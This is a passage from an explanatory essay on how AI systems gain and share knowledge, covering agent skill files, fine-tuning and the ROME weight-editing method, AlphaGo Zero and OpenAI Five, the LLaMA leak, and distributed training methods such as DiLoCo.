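| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. This doesn't mean that the text was always bad, because when Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs, they found that the second session often never opened the files. In other cases, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. But some of the files did contain confident mistakes. For a task about a scanned 3D object, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres, and both attempts that used the file gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The skill written by a person warned against assuming millimetres. (The organisers later changed the check to accept that reading too, so the example is less clear-cut than it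 looks.)

The size of the loss also depends on the test. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of SkillsBench found a drop of only 1.3 points. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, gave the agent 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem, and found that self-written skills were usually not enough.

It would be surprising if such files helped much, because a model that only writes down what it already believes gains no new information about the task. The results change when the model can practise and see how it did. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt tasks with a skill while another, running on the same model, studied the failures and revised the skill. A separate reviewer rejected revisions that were unusable or changed nothing of substance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 56.4 per cent of 83 SkillsBench tasks with the skills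 written by people and 60.7 per cent with those revised through practice.

*VeriHarness* (2026) reports a similar result for skills that help a model check its work. The model started with an empty library, learned from its failures, and ended up with better checking skills than people had written. But more rounds of revision don't always help. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a small experiment from another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, in which accuracy rose and then fell over four rounds of revising model-written skills based on the agent's own runs. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that skill collections usually do better when new skills are tested before being added than when all are accepted.

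So a skill file can come about much as Eurisko's rules of thumb did, through one system's trial and error. Finding what works takes many attempts, but once it is in a file, another agent can read it in seconds.

### Twenty kilobytes and hundreds of gigabytes

A 20-kilobyte skill is longer than most, since half of the roughly 767,000 skills that Li and colleagues measured were under 7.2 kilobytes. At four bytes per token, it is 5,000 tokens long, or about 3,700 English words. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested skills on several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model's file is 284 gigabytes, about 14 million times the size of the skill. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send the skill in under a thousandth of a second, while the weights would take about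 38 minutes.

The flood skill can be this short because it doesn't have to explain what the model already knows, such as English, the programming language Python and what a statistical distribution is. In complexity theory, the length of the shortest description depends on what the receiver already has, and a description that is short for one receiver may be useless to another. A randomly initialised network of 284 billion weights would output meaningless text if given the same 5,000 tokens.

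The ratio of 14 million exaggerates the point somewhat, since most of the weights have little to do with floods. Better evidence comes from giving the same skills to different models. The weakest model in SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved only from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent, while GLM 5.1, in the same harness, went from 32.7 to 58.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 started at 51.5 per cent in that harness and gained less than GLM 5.1, probably because it could already do more of the tasks unaided. Skills seem to help most when a model is capable enough to follow them but lacks the knowledge they contain. Cheng and colleagues compared nine combinations of model and harness and found that on 32 of 87 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The recommended procedure hindered some agents because they had trouble carrying it out or adapting it.

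Cyc's inference engine could apply rules of logic but had no background knowledge of its own, so people had to write down everything it would need, and 24.5 million axioms were not enough.

### Putting the same knowledge into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on a skill's text would make the skill last beyond one conversation, but Li and colleagues say that doing this for every field is expensive and makes the model less general. Teaching a model a single fact this way is also surprisingly hard. A gradient step on a sentence makes each word more likely after the particular words that precede it. The loss doesn't directly reward the model for being able to use the fact in any other way.

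In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could recite it but answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly. When each biography appeared in five versions, with different wording and sentence order, the models got more than 95 per cent right. Five versions were enough for six simple facts about each person, but there is no reason to think that five is enough in general.

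A model trained on many rewordings of a fact may still not learn what follows from it. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is called Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model supplied the right name about 97 per cent of the time when given the description, but almost never supplied the description when given the name, because every training sentence had put the description first. Language models can easily make the connection in both directions when the sentence is in their context.

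Engineers can also skip the examples and edit the weights directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a method called ROME, which treats a table of weights W in the middle of the network as a kind of lookup table. A subject such as the Eiffel Tower reaches this table as a list of numbers k, and the product Wk carries information about it to later layers. To move the tower to Rome, the method first finds a list v that would make the network answer "Rome", then changes W so that it turns k into v. The simplest change that does this is

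W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required, and any input at right angles to k gives the same result as before. ROME uses a refined version of this formula that accounts for the inputs the table usually receives, so it disturbs other facts less.

The edited model often gives the new answer to rephrased questions too. But one fact usually implies others. If Jack is Johnny Depp's son, he is also the brother of Depp's daughter Lily-Rose. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such implications with about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the model's prompt worked better. Cyc would have handled this case easily, since its engine can apply every relevant rule to a new axiom as soon as somebody adds it.

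These experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The remedies researchers have found all involve training on much more text than the original. In 2024, Zitong Yang and colleagues wanted a model with 8 billion weights to learn the contents of a collection of articles and stories totalling 1.3 million tokens. They had a larger model write 455 million tokens, 350 times as much as the original, about how the people and things in the collection were related. After training on this text, the smaller model correctly answered about 56 per cent of questions about the collection without having it in context, up from about 39 per cent.

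In a related approach from 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the facts into a model's context, had it write out what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model handled reversals and other simple deductions much better. The method works only if the model that writes the conclusions can already understand the facts when it reads them.

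## AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five on starting over or carrying on

Skill files and training text pass on what people or other systems have already found out. It is hard to say how much this inherited knowledge helps with common sense or language, because nobody can start a second civilisation without it and compare the two. With games, researchers can make the comparison by starting one network from random weights and another from human games or an older network, then having the two play each other. DeepMind, Google's AI company, and OpenAI did roughly this between 2017 and 2019. Their systems are old now, but they still provide the cleanest evidence on the question.

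### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at the board game Go. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned without any human games.

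AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. At first both outputs are worthless. Before each move, the program searches 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favors moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this value in the running average for every move that led there.

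Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 10 per cent, but the search finds that A loses a group of stones a few moves later. The search might try A 300 times, B 1,100 times and everything else 200 times. The program will then probably play B. It also stores the position with each move's share of the tries, 69 per cent for B and 19 per cent for A.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which the program records as z = 1 or z = −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. For each stored position, the loss is

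(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here p is the network's probability for a move, π is the share of simulations in which the search chose it, and the sum runs over all moves. The squared part is the same kind of error as in the taxi example, applied to the result of the game. The other part is the loss that language models have in pretraining, with the search's preferences in place of the actual next word. After training on such positions, the network rates B above A without any search. The program then searches with the improved network, finds better moves still, and the cycle repeats.

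Training therefore teaches the network to choose, without search, the moves it would choose more slowly with search, though it never fully succeeds. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about 75 per cent of games. Anyone who copied the weights but not the search program would have got a much weaker player.

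AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, each game takes a minute, so playing them one after another would have taken about nine years. DeepMind must have run more than a thousand games at once.

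Only AlphaGo Zero's weights started from scratch. The program was given the complete rules of Go, a network whose shape matched the grid of the board, and the information that rotated or mirrored positions are equivalent. DeepMind tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run.

### What human games were worth

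Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same architecture on human moves from an online Go server. It learned to predict the person's move in 60.4 per cent of test positions. It played better than AlphaGo Zero's network at the start and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. But the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

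The result makes sense because a network that learns to imitate people gets a lower loss for predicting a bad move whenever a person played one. Self-play training does not reward this, because its loss depends on which moves the search favored and who won. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

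But this comparison doesn't show that human games are useless as a starting point, because the imitating network never went on to play against itself. AlphaGo Master is a closer test because it had the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began its training with human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match can't isolate the effect of the human games. Silver and colleagues estimate that learning without human data takes only a few hours longer, so starting from human games seems to have saved little time in Go and given no lasting advantage.

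AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the same things that people had, including standard corner sequences, some of which it later replaced with new ones. But a system that learns by itself doesn't necessarily learn in the order a teacher would choose. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn, only much later in training.

A smaller experiment tested how much the design of the network receiving the data matters. DeepMind trained four networks on the same collection of AlphaGo Zero's games. They differed only in architecture, ranging from the design used in the version that beat Lee to the one used in AlphaGo Zero. Newer layers added more than 600 Elo points, and predicting both moves and winners with one network added about 600 more. Architecture alone therefore made a very large difference to how well the networks played after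 learning from the same excellent games.

### AlphaZero's three separate networks

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a slightly more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, Go and shogi, or Japanese chess. (Reinforcement learning is training on rewards, such as the result of a game.) Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. The four hours are misleading in the same way as AlphaGo Zero's three days, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

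*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. The method was general, as DeepMind used the same code, architecture and nearly all the same settings for each game. But it trained a separate network from random weights for each one, so nothing the chess network had learned helped with shogi, although a person who knows chess has a head start there. If training takes a few hours and generating the games requires only computing time, there is little reason to transfer what a network has learned.

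### Surgery on OpenAI Five

Starting over is less attractive when training takes months, as it did for OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a copy of the same network, which had about 159 million weights. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI had restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and left some decisions, such as which items to buy, to hand-written scripts.

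Like AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five began with random weights and learned from games against itself and its earlier versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the task kept changing during OpenAI Five's ten months of training. The game's publisher released new versions with new items and abilities, and the engineers gave the network more information, more choices and more weights. After many of these changes, the old weights no longer fitted the new network. Engineers usually respond by training again from random weights. Berner and colleagues instead used what they called surgery, converting the old weights so that the new network would play just as the old one had, and then continued training.

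The taxi network shows how a trained network can be given a new input. Suppose it has learned fare = 3 × distance, and we add waiting time to get fare = 3 × distance + 0 × minutes. Because the new weight is zero, every estimate stays the same. Now a ride of 2 kilometres with 4 minutes of waiting costs 8 euros, and the network outputs 6. The gradient for the new weight is 2 × (6 − 8) × 4 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises this weight from 0 to 0.16 and the price per kilometre from 3 to 3.08. The estimate rises to 6.80, so the network has begun to use waiting time without first losing what it had learned.

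To widen a layer of the network, the engineers added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new units therefore had no effect on the next layer until training changed their outgoing weights. The incoming weights had to be random because units with identical weights would compute the same thing, and gradient steps would never make them differ.

This trick failed for the part of the network that carries information from one moment to the next, because its outputs feed back into it. When the engineers doubled this part, expanding the network from 44 million to 157 million weights, they gave the new weights random values just small enough not to noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

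Some changes also had to be introduced gradually. At first, a script decided when to spend gold to revive a dead hero. When the engineers gave the network control of this action all at once, it used the action badly, then adapted the rest of its strategy to games in which every player did the same. After that, they introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly increased that share.

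Over ten months, the team performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many unsuccessful ones. They moved the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG, which would have been impossible if they had needed to start over.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained another agent, called Rerun, from random weights. Rerun had the final network design and game version from the start, so it needed no surgery. In the comparison below, a petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations).

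| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months, including 180 days of training | about 8 weeks |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
| Weights at the start | random, then carried through 20 changes | random |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98 per cent of games against OpenAI Five |

The compute figures cover only the gradient steps, which made up about 30 per cent of the cost. Berner and colleagues also warn that the total for OpenAI Five is rough. Even so, Rerun became much stronger than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute, and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

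Nobody could have trained Rerun in June 2018, so its result is a weaker argument for starting over than it seems. The engineers arrived at its network design, inputs and training settings by working on OpenAI Five. They also needed a skilled agent to test features that matter only in skilled play. Berner and colleagues calculate that training from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months, although they admit that they would then have made fewer changes. Rerun inherited the results of this work but no weights, much as a newborn animal inherits a tested design from its ancestors but none of their memories.

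Berner and colleagues didn't establish why the inherited weights led to a weaker player. Early habits may have persisted. The agent learned early to prefer large group fights, and its later play kept much of that style. The surgery tools also couldn't easily remove parts of the network. After a brief experiment with one input, the engineers left in place 128 numbers that no longer had any purpose. Much later, someone looking for a bug set them all to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered one, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

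In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues saw similar effects in smaller agents. They found that agents that learn from a growing store of experience tend to rely too much on what they encountered first. Periodically resetting part of the network to random values, while keeping the stored experience, improved the agents' performance.

But training history can also help. The Divine Rapier, an item in Dota 2, drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. In Rerun, where the item was available from the start, agents that began to use it got worse. This did not happen to OpenAI Five, perhaps because the engineers added the item only after they had changed the reward so that each hero shared fully in the team's success.

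### Learning from an older agent's behaviour

Surgery works only when engineers know which parts of the old network correspond to which parts of the new one. A new agent can also learn from the old agent's behaviour, even if their architectures differ. OpenAI used this second approach with a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed routinely reusing the results of earlier training instead of training every new agent from scratch. It focused on passing an existing agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to a new agent that learns by estimating how much reward each action will bring. The new agent starts by imitating the old one but relies on imitation less as training continues, so a mediocre teacher need not limit its student for long. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained from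 scratch at playing Atari video games, controlling a simulated running humanoid and steering balloons in the stratosphere.

This approach combines some advantages of both OpenAI runs. The new agent starts with fresh weights, as Rerun did, so it may escape some of the old agent's habits. It also skips the long early stage of acting almost at random. However, it still needs training, while surgery preserves the old skill immediately.

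### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

In his earlier debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in one AI system's abilities. People had developed Go tactics over centuries and taught them to young children, but AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better. It was also simpler than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory, whereas Hanson expected AI companies to depend on components from many others. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them.

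Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He pointed out that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries. If Hanson's side thought the rest of the world was different because it contains facts that even a very fast learner can't acquire quickly, he wanted them to state this assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

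Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like others computer science had produced. Methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data are also simple and far better than people at those tasks. Software for broad tasks, however, usually combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of an AI that could do most jobs in the economy, so he learned little from one more tool. He thought the complexity of systems that really are broad would be the best evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance would also influence his view.

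Language models have since become the broadest AI systems, and they support parts of both positions. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that much of it also fits OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each was a simple, standard architecture that beat many specialised programs once it had enough computing power. This favours Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can be very general. But these models learned from vast amounts of human writing so, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they didn't discard accumulated knowledge. Hanson was right that a broad system needs a lot of detail, but training put most of it into the weights, so a market of specialised companies didn't have to supply it piece by piece.

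### Learning from experience outside games

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI must move beyond learning only from human data and learn from its own interactions with the world. Sutton presents the same thesis in Amii's recorded lecture *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

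One reason is that they think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Another is that human data can't contain what people haven't discovered. They imagine a model trained to reason like people of a thousand or five thousand years ago, which might have explained physical events through gods or spirits. Such a system could have found its errors only by making predictions and testing them against the world.

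*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human data doesn't limit an AI to human ability. It gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years but never found the laws of their motion. A model that learned to predict his next entry increasingly well would eventually have to represent those laws, so it would understand something that Brahe did not. This is a good argument where people have recorded the relevant facts without understanding them. If nobody has made the necessary measurement, a person or machine still has to make it.

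Experience is easier to get in games than in most other settings. A Go program can simulate the consequences of any move exactly, learn the result for certain, and lose a million games without harming anybody. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Dota 2 hides information, but OpenAI could still run it on tens of thousands of processors at once, and its agent needed that much experience. When Berner and colleagues used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, learning could take twice as long. There aren't enough patients or companies for a system to learn medicine or management this way. Even in Dota 2, people had to design a reward for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, because wins alone were too rare a signal.

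The strongest general AI systems still begin with pretraining on human text, then learn from practice on tasks whose results a program or another model can check. Silver and Sutton's own leading example, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, follows this order. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

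Attempts to do without human examples have mostly removed them only from the later stage of training. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model invents programming problems, solves them, and runs code to check the answers. They described it as learning from zero data because people supplied none of the problems. But the model had already learned to read and program from human text and code. So had the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned to reason by trial and error without worked solutions. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, couldn't tell a good move from a bad one when self-play began.

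## One trained model run as many copies

Even a network with a trillion weights takes minutes to copy. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading two of the models, with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). The link spread quickly, and someone even asked Meta to add it to its own page for the LLaMA code, as CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

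Meta had trained the larger model on 2,048 chips for about three weeks. At two bytes per weight, its file was 130 gigabytes, which someone with a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download in under three hours. Meta sent takedown notices, but these could not remove the copies already on people's computers, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running the models at home.

### How many copies could run at once

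A developer that has just trained a large model also has the hardware to run it many times over. Suppose training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware then performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time, so the full model might have a trillion.) Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, needs 2 × 10¹² operations a second. The number of copies is therefore

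5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 29 million.

Given these figures, this is an upper bound, because it assumes the chips work as efficiently when writing text as they did in training. In training, a network processes all the tokens of a passage together. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Operators reduce the fetching per token by using one set of weights for many conversations at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a model like DeepSeek's V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its chips fully. At 2,400 each, the 29 million "copies" would be conversations sharing about 12,000 sets of weights.

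The calculation also leaves out the work of processing the earlier text in each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer, and it assumes that the developer stops training anything else. Five times as many active weights would mean a fifth as many copies. Running the model with less precise arithmetic could raise the number somewhat. Even a tenth of the estimate would be nearly 3 million copies.

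In an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its best human ones. Since thousands of copies would share the cost of training, it could be worth giving a single AI the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Identical engineers have identical blind spots, so they would probably catch fewer of each other's mistakes than the same number of different people would.

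### Hinton's comparison with brains

Copying spreads what one system has already learned. Geoffrey Hinton argues that copies can also learn faster than any single system by dividing the experience among themselves.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital chips give the same results from the same numbers, so a model can move to another machine when the first one breaks. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own neurons and is lost when they die, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A younger brain can get the knowledge only by slowly learning to imitate what the older one says and does.

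A ten-word sentence, with each word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, carries at most about 156 bits. If a trillion-weight network records the change in each weight as one byte, the full set of changes is 8 trillion bits, roughly as many as 51 billion such sentences can carry. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 8,000 years to say them all.

In Hinton's account, thousands of identical digital agents each look at different data, then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He made much the same case in Cambridge in May 2023, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a summary from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

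The argument depends on AI staying digital. Hinton has also explored analog chips that would use far less power by exploiting the quirks of each chip. A network trained on one would be mortal too, because it would rely on that chip's quirks. In *Hinton* (2023), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a user called the gears to ascension suggested scanning such a chip to make an imperfect copy, then training the copy on the original's outputs. This might produce a better replica than training alone, though nobody in the discussion had evidence that it would.

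### Why averaging works, and when it stops working

The taxi network can be used to check Hinton's claim about averaging. Two copies start with w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The first trains on the ride of 2 kilometres for 6 euros, which gives a gradient of −16 and raises its weight to 1.8. The second trains on a ride of 1 kilometre for 3 euros. Its gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4, so its weight rises to 1.2. The two weights average 1.5. A single network trained on both rides together would average the gradients to −10, so its weight would also become 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5.

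This works for any number of weights and copies. Let M copies start from the same weights w, and let Lₘ be the loss of copy m on its own data. After one step with learning rate η, that copy's weights are w − η∇Lₘ(w), where ∇ stands for the gradient. Averaged over all the copies, this is

(1/M) Σ (w − η∇Lₘ(w)) = w − η∇[(1/M) Σ Lₘ](w),

because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. The right-hand side is one step of training on all the data at once, as long as each copy has the same amount. With a thousand copies, each has to process only a thousandth of the data.

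The equation holds only if every copy calculates its gradient at the same w. After the first step, one taxi network is at 1.8 and the other at 1.2, so this is no longer true. If both take a second step on their own rides before averaging, they reach 2.28 and 1.38, with an average of 1.83. The single network that trains on both rides reaches 1.875. This small difference does little harm here because both copies are approaching the same answer, 3.

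With more weights, the copies can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose the formula is fare = a × b × distance. After long separate training, one copy might have a = 1 and b = 3, and the other a = 3 and b = 1. Both give the correct fare of 3 euros per kilometre. Averaging their weights gives a = 2 and b = 2, which makes the fare 4 euros per kilometre. Large networks have many more ways to store the same skill, so the average of two good networks can be a bad one. The risk is greater when engineers merge networks that didn't start from the same weights.

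### Averaging every few hundred steps

Ordinary training on many chips averages the gradients after every step, which requires very fast connections between the chips. If copies can train separately for longer between averages, slower connections are enough.

The idea comes from training on phones and other consumer devices, where privacy or slow connections prevent a company from collecting all the data in one place. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the original method, federated averaging. A server sends the model to many devices, each device trains it for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting changes.

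Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted this to pretraining language models in *DiLoCo*. Eight groups of chips each trained their own copy and communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, which averages at every step, yet the resulting model was just as good.

At the start of each round, all the workers have the same weights θ. Each one trains for H steps on its own share of the data and ends with weights θₘ. The workers then calculate the average difference,

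Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ),

and treat it as if it were a gradient. Subtracting Δ from θ would simply give the average of the workers' weights. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one, so the model moves further in directions that several rounds agree on. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports perplexities for different values of H on the same language-modelling task. A perplexity of 34 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

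| Steps between averages | Two workers | Four workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.13 | 34.12 |
| 128 | 35.35 | 33.33 |
| 512 | 36.37 | 35.99 |

With two workers, the model got worse as the copies trained longer between averages. With four, averaging every 128 steps was better than averaging every step, so the smaller differences may not mean much. At 512 steps, both versions were clearly worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* attributes this to the copies drifting further apart, as the taxi example suggests, which makes their average change a poorer guide to what they would have learned together.

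Each copy needs to average its weights with only some of the others. In *NoLoCo* (2025), each copy averaged with a subgroup, and models of up to 6.8 billion weights learned as fast as with DiLoCo or up to 4 per cent faster.

The copies also don't have to wait for each other, which matters because chips break down. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, lets every worker continue at its own speed. A central program collects weights from the workers that are ready, combines them so that workers that have processed more text have more influence, and sends back the result. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a cluster divided among 16 workers spent 86 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for an undivided cluster, even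 though the undivided cluster could carry on without the failed chips. The team's real training runs used on the order of a thousand chips, and the resulting models did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

These experiments support Hinton's argument as it applies to pretraining. DiLoCo also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of text. But the copies were all learning to predict text, and DiLoCo synchronized them every few hundred steps. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about copies that have spent six months in different jobs.

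### Bits sent and knowledge gained

The billions of sentences in Hinton's comparison measure how much data the copies can exchange, not how much they learn from it. DiLoCo's copies sent one five-hundredth of the usual data and learned about as much, so most of what ordinary training sends must be unnecessary. The momentum method in the 2025 experiments cut the traffic further, from DiLoCo's 94 gigabytes to 6.7 with two workers, while perplexity rose only from 35.35 to 35.48.

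Researchers can also estimate a network's knowledge by measuring how much it can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no pattern. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only by memorising it, so the researchers used the improvement to calculate how many bits the model had stored. As they added sequences, the total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes, less than half the size of the file, though the largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion weights.

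Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight from Allen-Zhu and Li, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the main model unchanged. On one model, an adapter stored 2 bits per weight, and its true capacity may be higher. If that rate holds more widely, an adapter with 10 million weights could store 2.5 megabytes.

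The amount of data that copies can exchange doesn't determine how useful a particular exchange is. Suppose a copy spends a week with a client and learns that she wants shorter reports and hates pie charts. Sharing this by averaging weights could involve sending a terabyte of weight changes, when one sentence in the other copies' context would be enough, as with a skill file. Exchanging weights is more likely to be necessary for skills that people can't put into words.

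### Could deployed copies pool what they learn at work?

Patel (2025) uses the saxophone to illustrate such skills. In his example, a student gets one attempt at playing, then leaves and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, no student will play well at the first attempt. Patel thinks current language models are in this position. He has spent over a hundred hours using them to build tools for his podcast, and finds that a model drafting an essay with him improves after he rewrites a few of its paragraphs, but loses what it has learned about his taste when the session ends.

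Patel expects copying to make a huge difference if models can learn on the job. Copies would work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks it might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved the learning method further.

After copies have worked apart for months, their weights may be too different to average. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that avoids this problem. Specialised agents would do their jobs, and a central model would then learn from all of them through distillation. The agents' weights wouldn't need to match, but the central model would need another round of training each time.

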